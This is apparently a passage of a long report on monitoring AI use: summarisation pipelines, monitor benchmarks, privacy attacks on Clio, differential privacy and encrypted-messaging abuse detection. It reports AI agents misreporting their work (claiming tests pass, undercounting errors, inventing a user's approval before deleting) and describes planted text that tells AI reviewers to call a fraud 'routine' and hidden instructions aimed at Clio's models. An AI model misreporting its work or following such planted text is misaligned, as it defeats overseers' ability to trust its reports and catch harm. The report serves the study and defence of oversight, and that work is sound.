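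The first model receives a single exchange, meaning a prompt and Claude's reply. With computer use, an exchange can include screenshots and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model summarises the exchange in a few hundred tokens, using a set structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world consequences, and facts such as the languages used. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's exact instructions because they could help someone attack the summariser.

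Next, a model receives many of these summaries together. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, but 300 summaries of 400 tokens each total only 120,000 tokens, less than some single exchanges. The model then writes a usage summary, normally about one account, that breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative exchanges.

The model also assigns a harm grade, using instructions that define several tiers and give examples of each. The grade determines which accounts a person looks at. The model is told to flag obviously harmful behaviour even if it isn't among the examples, which is how the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

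Finally, a reviewer reads the usage summary. If the reviewer agrees that it suggests a violation, they open the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample is a useful check because the model that wrote the summary also chose the citations, but it works only for common behaviour. A random sample of 20 exchanges has a 64% chance of including at least one harmful exchange if 5% of the account's exchanges are harmful, but only a 5% chance if the account has a single harmful exchange out of 400.

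A summary of a few hundred tokens can still include a diagnosis or a bank balance. If summaries didn't have the same access rules as the original text, staff could use them to learn details from conversations they weren't allowed to open.

### Why this finds click farms

A click farm clicks on adverts so that advertisers pay for visitors who don't exist. Suppose a click farm's account asks Claude 400 times to open a web page and click a button. People who test websites make the same request, so a classifier that scores each exchange separately might reasonably give each one a 2% chance of being harmful. The account then has the same 2% average as an honest tester's. Adding up the 400 scores doesn't help, because they don't show which button Claude clicked or whose page it was on.

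The summaries can keep those facts. Suppose each of the click farm's 400 summaries records Claude clicking an advert on a different, unrelated site and then closing the page. A tester's summaries would more likely record Claude clicking the same checkout button on one site, finding a fault and trying again. Any one of the click farm's summaries could pass for a test, but a model that processes them together can detect the pattern. Request counts might also flag this account, but they couldn't distinguish it from one running automated tests.

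Sumers and colleagues report that, apart from the work of known red-teamers, the most harmful behaviour they found in real computer use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious misuse in the first months, or the summaries may have missed it.

### What the quality check measured

Anthropic staff compared summaries with the original conversations, which came from both real use and internal red-teaming. They rated whether each summary was accurate (contained nothing invented) and complete (captured everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". A rating of "Yes" or "Mostly" counted as good enough to judge harm. By that standard, 96% of the summaries were sufficiently accurate and 98% were sufficiently complete.

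These are good results, but they don't establish recall. The published account doesn't give the number of summaries checked or separate figures for harmful exchanges. Suppose an overseer has 10,000 exchanges, of which 20 are harmful. If 2% of the summaries are incomplete, there are 200 poor ones, and these could include all 20:

| | Harmful exchanges with poor summaries | Harmless exchanges with poor summaries | Total |
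|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0 of 20 | 200 of 9,980 | 200 |
| Worst case | 20 of 20 | 180 of 9,980 | 200 |

Both rows are 98% complete, but every harmful exchange has a good summary in the first and none does in the second. If poor summaries occurred at random, they would affect fewer than one of the 20 harmful exchanges on average. But poor summaries could well be more common among harmful exchanges, because some users disguise what they are doing and a summariser may share the misconception that made the chatbot's answer harmful.

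A better check would score summaries of known harmful exchanges separately. If 100 such summaries were all complete, the overseer could be about 95% confident that the true share of incomplete ones was below 3%. The exchanges could come from red-teaming, although real misuse may look different.

A complete interaction summary is also only the first requirement. For the system to catch a harmful exchange, three things have to go right:

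recall = *a* × *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the share of harmful exchanges whose summaries keep the decisive detail, *b* is the share of those details that also appear in the usage summary, and *c* is the share of those that get a grade high enough for review. With invented values of 98%, 80% and 90%, recall is about 71%.

Sumers and colleagues found usage summaries "highly reliable" in practice and compared the harm grades with reviewers' verdicts, but they published no figures for either. In the workflow they describe, reviewers opened the text only when the usage summary looked suspicious, so a comparison with their verdicts would tend to miss any harm that didn't show in the summary.

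### A test in which every task was harmful

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CUAHarm, a benchmark that includes 52 tasks known in advance to be harmful, such as disabling a firewall or leaking confidential files. AI agents that operate a computer worked on these tasks in an isolated test system while a second model monitored their actions. In the main setting, the monitor also received the task and the agent's written reasoning.

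In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, the monitors averaged 72%, and hierarchical summarisation added at most 4 percentage points, or two of the 52 tasks. In a revised version from September 2025, with newer agents and an additional monitor, the average was 77% and the gain from summaries was up to 13%.

The 72% that the paper reports as accuracy is recall, because the score includes no harmless tasks. A monitor that flagged everything would get 100%. Anthropic's 98% is the share of summaries that a person found complete, probably for exchanges that were mostly harmless. The two figures don't conflict, because a complete summary may still not lead to a flag.

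In one CUAHarm task, the agent had to secretly copy a user's pictures into another folder, ready for someone to steal. A monitor that received only the agent's commands described this as a "legitimate file management operation". The commands included every action but gave no sign of the purpose. The same monitor flagged the task when it also received the agent's reasoning, which repeated the word "stealthily".

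Seeing the agent's reasoning helped the monitor in most cases. For one pair of agent and monitor, recall was 75.0% with the reasoning and 63.9% without it. Occasionally the reasoning made detection worse. When an agent had to overheat a processor until the computer shut down, the monitor that saw the reasoning mistook this for a stress test the user had requested, while the monitor that saw only the commands flagged it.

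By default, agents in CUAHarm could take at most 15 steps on each task, so hierarchical summarisation also had no pattern across hundreds of exchanges to find. The result is therefore weak evidence about click farms, but it is more relevant than the 98% figure to an overseer worried about one harmful session.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, ran a larger test that did include harmless cases. They tried 17 monitor designs on about 6,200 transcripts. In some of the harmful ones, a user split a project into innocuous requests. In others, an outsider planted an instruction in something the agent opened, such as an email, and the agent obeyed it (prompt injection).

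Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split-up projects and 0.99 on planted instructions, where guessing scores 0.5. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on planted instructions. This is partly a result of the test's design, because the harmless transcripts contained the same planted instructions and differed only in that the agent refused to follow them. A summary for a reviewer should therefore record what the model did as well as what people asked it to do. The scores may not carry over to real traffic, because a language model wrote most of each transcript, including the tool results.

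### How a summary hides a failure

Most of the ways in which a summary can go wrong fit into one short invented session with an agent that controls a web browser:

1. The user writes that he is helping his elderly mother tidy up her finances and has her permission. He supplies her bank password.
2. The agent logs in and replaces her phone number and email address with his.
3. The agent opens the account's inbox. The bank has noted a call from the mother, who did not ask for the change and wants it reversed.
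4. The user pastes in an electricity bill for £60, and the agent pays it. The pasted text includes a line telling any AI that reviews the session to call it routine bill payment.
5. The agent transfers £4,000 from the mother's account to the user's own.
6. The agent reports that the bills are paid and the account is in order.

One summariser might write:

> The user was helping his mother manage her finances. The assistant updated contact details, paid household bills and moved some money between family accounts. The mother had a question about the contact details. This was routine bill payment, and the account is now in order.

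Another might write:

> The user says he has his mother's permission, but nothing in the session confirms it. The assistant replaced her contact details with his (step 2). It then opened a note saying she had not asked for this change and wanted it reversed (step 3), but did not reverse it. It paid one £60 bill (step 4), then sent £4,000 from her account to the user's (step 5). Step 4 contains pasted text meant to influence reviewers.

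A reviewer would probably dismiss the first in seconds but investigate the second. Yet nearly every phrase in the first has some basis in the session, so a hurried rater might well mark it "Mostly" accurate.

The summary's worst fault is leaving out that the £4,000 went to the user. A summariser with a few hundred tokens has to drop most of a long session, and a single transfer takes up very little of the log, however important it is.

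The summary also softens what it keeps. The mother's demand to reverse the change becomes "a question", and a large payment becomes "some money".

"Household bills" is an overgeneralisation, since the agent paid only one. Language models are prone to this error. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

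Those rates come from science writing and old models, so they don't measure how often today's summarisers overgeneralise about conversations. But a usage summary also generalises from particular cases. If 290 of an account's 300 exchanges concern bookkeeping, "uses Claude for bookkeeping" is a natural summary, but it omits the other ten, which may be the ones that matter.

The first sentence of the bad summary presents the user's claim as fact. A summariser told to record intent can easily take it from what the user wrote, and a user who means harm has good reason to state an innocent purpose. Adding "the user states that" would avoid the mistake.

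The bad summary also gets the order of events wrong. It puts the mother's "question" after the transfer, but in the session the agent had already opened her objection when it sent the money, which makes the transfer much worse.

Monitors in general are poor at flagging harm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment the attack achieved its goal. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email and mails out the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 1 is too early to justify stopping the agent, and a flag at message 71 is too late to stop the theft. On split-up projects, every monitor located the harm poorly, even those that were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. A reviewer who follows such a flag may open the wrong part of a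 long log and find nothing wrong.

Finally, the phrase "routine bill payment" came from the line the user had planted. A summariser has to process text from people who may want to mislead it, and it may follow instructions in that text. A good summariser would report the planted line instead, because an attempt to influence reviewers is itself suspicious.

A summariser can also make the opposite mistake and describe something that never happened. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of unsafe behaviour by computer-using agents, allows for this in its evaluation. If the summary of a run contains an invented action, later stages repeat the claim. The study's instructions for checking a case are to compare each alleged action with the recorded steps and to ignore words such as "malicious" until that is done. An overseer who skips this check could suspect an innocent customer.

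### When an agent reports on its own work

The bad summary's last words, "the account is now in order", came from the agent. The agent under review writes its own closing report, which is part of the log that a separate summariser processes. If the summariser copies the agent's claims, its summary is no more reliable than the agent.

Many software developers rely on these closing reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared them with the logs in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A model given only the report scored about 0.2 out of 1 when it tried to list the kinds of action the agent had taken.

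Any summary has to be shorter than the log, so a low percentage alone doesn't show that the reports are bad. A more worrying result is that reviewers would get little warning of trouble from the reports. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

Agents usually stated what they were going to do, then abandoned about 28% of the steps. Their reports tended to match their work when they kept to the plan, but the further they departed from it, the more their reports resembled the plan instead. The researchers don't know why, and they stress that the pattern is not evidence of intent.

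Some claims had no support in the logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run a test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand, chosen from those that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and found that the logs did not support 63 of them. These claims were unusually difficult, so the unsupported share of all claims is probably lower. They also had a language model judge the same claims, and it accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported ones. An overseer who uses a model to check agents' reports should first test that model against human judgement.

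Anthropic gives an example in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, its published account of how it tested the model. An employee released a change to a live service and asked Claude to watch for problems. Claude reported "no error signal at all", but it had searched for only one type of error while about 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. After the problem was discovered, Claude at first undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

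Claude then attributed another alert to the same incident, although that alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change. It had taken the claim from a subagent, a second copy of Claude that it had sent to investigate, and hadn't checked the times. The error survived because one report drew on another, as a usage summary draws on interaction summaries, and it came out only when the employee questioned it. Claude's explanation was that "my prose kept compressing away the load-bearing detail".

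The example comes from 886 everyday uses of the model inside Anthropic. An automated search found that Claude had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't in 16 of them (1.8%).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, gives a much lower figure of 0.18% for training tasks in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0.59% on the same tasks. So newer models seem to do this less often, but the classifier behind these figures flags only clear-cut contradictions. It would probably pass a report that said nothing false but left out the £4,000.

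A separate summariser avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it isn't a complete solution if both models come from the same family. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. An overseer could have another company's model summarise a sample of the same sessions, then check where the two summaries disagree.

### Making summaries easier to check

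A summariser that writes freely can leave out an awkward fact without anyone noticing. Fixed fields make the gap visible. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models, includes a prompt of this kind, which requires a verdict, the category and severity of any misbehaviour, and a quotation as evidence. For the invented bank session, a record with fixed fields might look like this:

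| Field | Entry | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, according to the user | Helping his mother with her finances, with her permission | 1 |
| Independent confirmation | None | – |
| What the agent changed or sent, in order | Mother's phone number and email replaced with the user's; £60 to an electricity company; £4,000 to the user | 2, 4, 5 |
| Objections or warnings | Mother wanted the new contact details reversed; the agent did not act on this | 3 |
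| Text that addresses AI reviewers | Yes, in the pasted bill | 4 |
| What the agent claimed at the end | Bills paid, account in order | 6 |

The fields separate the user's and the agent's claims from what the log records. They are also for facts instead of opinions, which helps when the summariser lacks expertise. In the medicines conversation, a field for "drugs mentioned and advice given" would include both drug names and the reassurance even if the summariser thought the combination was safe. A pharmacist could then spot the mistake. The form should also have space for anything unusual that its fields don't cover.

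Quotations let a reviewer judge the original words instead of a paraphrase. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a monitoring method in which one model selects at least ten steps from an agent's log as evidence and a second model evaluates them. If the first model finds nothing suspicious, it has to select steps showing that the agent followed its instructions. It submits the steps by number, so a program can retrieve the exact text.

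Step numbers are safer than quotations that a model types out, because models sometimes invent quotations. Anthropic reports a case in which Claude Fable 5.1 (the same model as Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards) needed a user's explicit approval before it could delete something, and supplied an approving quotation that the user had never written. A program that compares each quotation with the log would catch this immediately, but it wouldn't detect a genuine quotation that was chosen unfairly.

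Citations can also help the monitor. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that arranges an agent's log, without using a language model, before a monitor receives it. The program numbers each piece of evidence, keeps its original wording and location, and groups the pieces into what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied, in their original order.

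In one of their tests, monitors received real coding sessions that stopped just before the developer objected to something the agent had done. The monitors had to identify the decision and find the evidence for it. Seven of the eight models did better on all three measures with the arranged log than with the raw log. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 0.38 and 0.48 with the raw log and between 0.48 and 0.60 with the arranged one. But no model scored above 0.61, so a reviewer who relied on any of them would miss many of the decisions developers cared about.

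Claims about outcomes need a different kind of citation from claims about actions. An agent can cite the edit itself to support "I edited the file", but it has to cite a test run to support "all tests pass". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the software people use to read agents' reports should mark any claimed outcome for which the log contains no such check. In the bank session, the software would mark "the account is in order", giving a reviewer a reason to look at steps 2 to 5.

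All these checks require access to the original conversation, which outside researchers don't have. Quotations would help them check a summary but could also identify the user.

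## Keeping the outputs private, and what that costs detection

A provider that publishes summaries has to limit what each summary can reveal about any single conversation. Those limits also hide some of the harm an overseer is looking for.

### How easily summaries leak

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often the description of a group of conversations repeats something that only one person wrote. The test used 3,000 invented conversations, about 60% of which contained a unique string such as an email address or a phone number. Software grouped the conversations by topic and described each group by quoting examples from it. The descriptions repeated at least one planted string for 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. The risk to any one person was much lower, because the descriptions repeated only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings.

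Mehta tested a bad case by choosing a summariser that quotes, so the high rate is no surprise. The defence is more informative. Mehta hid every group with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted any text that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a planted string. This stopped all the leaks but cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The lost groups were the smallest, where an overseer might look for a rare harm. The deletion rules also included the format of the planted strings, so they would do less well against details with no fixed format, such as a description of someone's job, town and recent divorce.

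### An attack on a copy of Clio

Clio's descriptions don't quote conversations, and its models have instructions to leave out names. *CLIOPATRA*, which appeared in March 2026 and was accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tests whether a determined attacker can still extract private information. The three researchers used a local copy of Clio instead of attacking the real one. They gave it 1,000 public conversations from WildChat plus an invented medical conversation as the target, and repeated the test for 100 targets.

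The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease. The attacker planted conversations that contained hidden instructions for Clio's models and were likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's. The attacker could then see only the finished cluster descriptions.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Disease found by text search | Disease found with a language model's help | Targets for which a cautious attacker gave an answer | Share of those answers that were right |
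|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

In the two columns for diseases found, the attacker guessed whenever the descriptions revealed nothing. Guessing without Clio was right for 22% of targets, so the gain with Claude models was modest. The cautious attacker is more worrying because its answers were reliable. It answered for only 17 of the 100 targets, but it was right every time.

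Clio's minimum cluster size didn't prevent this, because the attacker's own conversations count towards the minimum. The researchers ran the final privacy check on 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. But someone who already knows a person's age, gender and symptoms can recognise that person from the combination.

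The attack became less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease of 26% of targets from 1,000 conversations, 8% from 10,000 and 2% from 100,000. Every answer it gave was still correct. The tests used invented patients and two older models, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates for today's Clio could be quite different. One of the researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped develop the main alternative to Clio, described below.

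### Anthropic's reply

In August 2026, Anthropic published the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers. It had first given them to a privacy lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. The lab couldn't identify any users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

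The Imperial lab worked from finished clusters, so its audit couldn't test an attack that plants conversations beforehand. Anthropic argues separately that such attacks are impractical because their difficulty is "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the study would address. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a tight cluster and get past automated and human review.

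The latest version of *CLIOPATRA* disputes this. Outside researchers know how their study is designed, so they or people they know could plant conversations to suit it. Malicious actors have already sent Claude millions of messages, as in the distillation campaigns. The paper argues that a privacy audit is most useful when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems practical today.

Anthropic's published analysis doesn't cover a person who both plants conversations and shapes the question. It covers an outsider who plants conversations without knowing the question, and a researcher who shapes the question without planting any conversations.

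However, random sampling is a better defence than the paper acknowledges, because it applies to the target too. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the target's conversation has only a 0.1% chance of being in the data, however many conversations the attacker plants. Someone trying to learn one particular person's diagnosis would nearly always fail. An attacker with thousands of possible targets would have better odds, and Clio's design doesn't limit how many targets an attacker can try.

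### What differential privacy guarantees

Even a table of percentages can reveal information about a single conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation shows high frustration, even if the table hides that row.

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise, and it puts a number on the protection. Let M be the whole procedure that turns conversations into a published report. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible reports E:

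P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing a conversation can make any report at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 1, about 2.7 times. The δ is a small allowance for failure, often around one in a million.

To publish a count privately, a provider can add a random error *n* whose probability is proportional to e^(−ε|n|). One extra conversation raises the true count by one, which changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters if the true count is 4,000 but makes a count of 12 almost meaningless.

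The guarantee also covers anything that people or software later work out from the report alone. But ε adds up across reports, so two reports on the same conversations, each with ε = 1, have a combined ε of 2.

### Google's private alternative to Clio

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio that has this guarantee from start to finish. It summarises conversations and places them on a map as Clio does, but its private version of k-means adds noise as it looks for cluster centres and releases only the centres. The system also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small.

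For the remaining clusters, a model picks up to five keywords for each of several sampled conversations from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and passes the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's name and description from them alone. Instructions hidden in a planted conversation never reach that second model, because each conversation can contribute at most five words from the list.

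*CLIOPATRA* also tests the same attack on Urania, using a list of diseases as the keywords to make the attack easier. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the attacker's answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise put unrelated diseases into some descriptions. At ε = 50, 65% were right with Claude and 100% with Qwen. The noise at ε = 25 therefore gave more protection against this attack than the theoretical guarantee, which is almost nothing because e^25 is about 72 billion.

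The protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on the same public conversations and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. At the weakest privacy setting (a total ε of 17), the overlap was 0.72 out of 1. At the strongest (a total ε of 5), it was 0.08, and the number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers suspect that the private clustering leaves out some kinds of conversation altogether, but they couldn't tell which.

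A language model that compared the two systems' descriptions preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. This offers an overseer little reassurance, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored their descriptions separately. The private descriptions can also miss what a conversation was about. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list.

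The researchers also tried to tell from the published descriptions whether the data included one sensitive conversation. They scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio; guessing would score 0.5 against either. With only 200 runs, a gap that small could be chance, and the attack was much cruder than the one in *CLIOPATRA*.

### Newer private systems

Urania's clusters get worse as privacy gets stronger because noise moves their centres away from the actual conversations. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) uses keywords instead of cluster centres. It extracts them from each conversation and keeps only those whose count is high enough after noise is added. A model proposes topics from the remaining keywords, another step sorts the conversations into those topics, and the process repeats within each topic.

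More noise then means fewer keywords and broader topics, but the topics still make sense. In tests at ε values from 0.1 to 10, a model matched texts to Calliope's topic descriptions much more easily than to Urania's. The two systems were about equal at keeping unrelated texts apart. The test collections included bank queries, tweets, film reviews and news stories, so performance on long chatbot conversations may differ. Calliope costs about $175 per million short texts, compared with $40 for Urania.

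If no keywords survive, Calliope's model proposes topics from its general knowledge rather than from the conversations. An overseer could then receive a sensible list of topics that omits a new kind of abuse.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions that analysts want to answer. It turns these into columns, such as the user's task and the assistant's response, and sorts each conversation into categories under each column. It then publishes a table of invented rows whose overall statistics resemble the real ones. On WildChat at ε = 1, a model given only this table correctly answered 63% of factual questions about the data. With Urania's output, it correctly answered 6%, mainly because cluster descriptions don't contain the statistics needed to answer the questions.

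SHIP's accuracy didn't improve with weaker privacy (it was 59% at ε = 10), so noise can't explain most of its errors. It also did badly when asked for the sequence of topics in each conversation. The published table contained too many short sequences and missed the longer ones, because few conversations share exactly the same long sequence. That would be a problem for an overseer who wants to know how people move from an innocent subject to a harmful one.

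### The limit on catching a single conversation

The guarantee that protects users also limits detection, and the limit follows directly from the definition. Suppose an overseer receives only a differentially private report and raises an alarm whenever it looks suspicious. Let D contain one harmful conversation, and let D′ be the same data without it. "The overseer raises an alarm" is just a set of possible reports, so:

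chance of an alarm with the harmful conversation ≤ e^ε × chance of an alarm without it + δ

If the overseer accepts a false alarm in 1% of reports, ε is 1 and δ is negligible, then:

chance of detection ≤ 2.718 × 1% ≈ 2.7%

This is the earlier likelihood-ratio limit, with e^ε as the largest possible ratio, so even a better model or a more experienced analyst can't exceed it. To detect one harmful conversation 80% of the time at the same false alarm rate, the overseer would need an ε of at least 4.4.

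Google's study of 2.1 million Gemini image conversations, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, had a total ε of at most 0.04. At that ε, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate could detect one abusive request from the report at most 1.04% of the time, so the report is practically useless for that purpose. It still revealed a great deal about common behaviour, with more than 800 clusters such as "Generating Met Gala Outfits and Red Carpet Looks".

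Random sampling helps to make such a small ε possible, because any given conversation is probably not in the sample. If a provider analyses a random fraction *q* of its conversations with a budget of ε, the budget for the full set is:

ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

With a 1% sample, an ε of 1.6 becomes about 0.04. But 99% of the harmful conversations never enter the analysis either.

### Why patterns can still show

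Harmful conversations are easier to detect when there are more of them. If D contains *k* of them, we can remove them one at a time, and each removal changes the chance of an alarm by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing all *k* changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε), as long as δ stays negligible. With ε = 1 and a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of an alarm is at most about 20% for three harmful conversations and 55% for four. For five, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer sets a limit.

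The formula gives only the best possible result, but a well-chosen count can come close to it. Suppose a model correctly counts the conversations in which a chatbot approved a dangerous combination of drugs. The true count is normally zero, and the provider publishes it with the noise described earlier. An overseer who accepts false alarms in 1% of reports would then detect the problem about this often:

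| Dangerous answers in the data | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 12 | 3.3% | Over 99% |
| 40 | 54% | Over 99% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The 12 dangerous answers among 4,000 conversations, which Clio's averages would have hidden, are easy to detect here at ε = 1 and nearly impossible to detect at ε = 0.1. A real model would make mistakes, and if it wrongly counted 1% of the harmless conversations as dangerous, the total would normally be around 40 and vary by about 6 from one report to the next, so 12 more would be suggestive but not conclusive.

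A system that discovers its own topics is far less sensitive than a count of a topic chosen in advance. When Urania builds its keyword list from private conversations, it keeps only words whose noisy count passes a threshold. By Liu and colleagues' formula, with five keywords per conversation, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a word must appear in about 67 conversations to have an even chance of making the list. A word that appears in 12 conversations has a chance of roughly one in 100,000.

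Follow-up questions also use up the privacy budget. If ten questions about the same conversations split a total ε of 1 evenly, each gets 0.1. An overseer who notices something odd may have very little budget left to investigate it.

### Protecting a conversation or a person

The limit also depends on what the guarantee protects, which in Urania is a single conversation. If a man has had 50 conversations about finding his former partner, then at ε = 1 the guarantee for all of them together weakens to a factor of e^50, which is no meaningful protection. His habit could therefore show up in a report, even though each conversation is well hidden.

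*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a way to protect everything a user has written. The provider fixes a list of concepts before it processes the data, so it can compare the same concepts from month to month. The system scores each text against the list, adds up each user's scores and scales the total down if it exceeds a set cap. It then combines the users' totals and adds noise. Razeghi tested the method on product and restaurant reviews, where one person may write many reviews.

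With this method, removing all of a user's conversations changes the chance of any given report by a factor of at most e^ε. The man with 50 conversations is now as well protected as someone with one. At ε = 1, an overseer with a 1% false alarm rate would detect him at most 2.7% of the time, even if he had 10,000 conversations.

A spam network would still be visible, because the privacy guarantee would normally apply to each account, not to the person who controls 500 of them. A fault that makes a chatbot give thousands of people the same wrong answer could also show up, if someone had asked for the right count. Strong user-level privacy therefore allows overseers to find widespread failures and large networks, but not one dangerous user.

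### Separate channels for statistics and for investigations

A provider that wants to publish statistics and also catch individuals needs a separate channel for each, with separate access rules. A single set of outputs with a moderate ε would probably do both jobs badly. Chen and colleagues exclude questions about individual records from their system because such questions are "inherently less compatible with privacy".

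Clio already divides its runs this way, into research and safety, but the research runs lack a mathematical guarantee of privacy. A channel for statistics should have differential privacy, ideally for each user. The channel for investigations needs exact signals, so access to it has to stay restricted.

An unusual published count can usefully prompt an investigation in the restricted channel without revealing anything new about anyone. But the investigation's results shouldn't go straight into the published statistics, because the privacy guarantee doesn't cover even a single exact figure from that channel. It also doesn't cover company threat reports that describe one banned user, so that user's privacy depends on how carefully the company chooses which details to publish.

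Access rules are stronger when the provider can't secretly change them. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses to analyse data from people's devices. Each device encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it, with what ε, and how many times. A key service inside protected hardware gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Google receives only differentially private totals, and outsiders can check the policies and the programs' code in a public log. The system doesn't yet protect against indirect leaks, such as from the programs' timing.

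If a policy in such a system allows only statistics, Google can't later decide to investigate one suspicious upload. A provider that wants to be able to investigate individual uploads would have to write that into the policy before it collects the data, and users and outside experts could see it there.

Differential privacy limits only what people can learn from the published report, so it doesn't hinder a safety team that has its own access to the conversations. It does hinder outside researchers and regulators, who have only the statistics. They can check whether a chatbot often gives dangerous advice about medicines, but not whether the provider missed the one conversation that led to a death. A regulator needs a legal right to use the restricted channel to find that out.

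## What encrypted messaging services catch without reading messages

End-to-end encryption prevents services such as WhatsApp and Signal from reading the messages they carry, but spammers, fraudsters and child abusers still use these services. To find these people, a service can use account records like those a phone company keeps, the few parts of an account that aren't encrypted, and reports from people who receive abusive messages.

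### How WhatsApp finds abusive accounts

WhatsApp looks for abuse when an account registers, while it sends messages, and when other people report or block it, according to the Northeast Herald. One warning sign at registration is a phone number from one country and a network address from another. Another warning sign is a new account that immediately sends many messages, Android Authority reported. Fortune (2019) quoted a WhatsApp engineer as saying that, of the accounts the company removed, it could ban 20% as soon as they registered.

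WhatsApp can also see profile photos, group photos and group descriptions, which NDTV lists as unencrypted. This makes it easy to find a group that advertises illegal images in its description, but not one that presents itself as a football club. Some years ago, WhatsApp said it was banning about 250,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing child exploitation images, according to The Quint.

Most bans are for spam and other bulk messaging. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) put these bans at over two million accounts a month, more than 75% of them without a recent user report. Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* now puts bans in total at "tens of millions" of accounts a month, "often without a recent user report", but gives no percentage.

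The monthly figures that India requires WhatsApp to publish suggest a bigger role for users. In September 2024, WhatsApp banned 8.58 million Indian accounts, including 1.66 million (19%) that no user had reported beforehand. This share isn't directly comparable with the older 75% figure, which covers only bulk messaging and ignores reports that weren't recent. But user feedback seems to play a part in most Indian bans.

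Few people contest a ban. In January 2025, WhatsApp received 4,212 appeals in India and restored 111 accounts, which Commsrisk calls an unusually high number. The scarcity of appeals could mean that the bans are accurate, or that people who lose an account just get another phone number. The figures also don't show WhatsApp's recall, the share of abusive accounts it catches.

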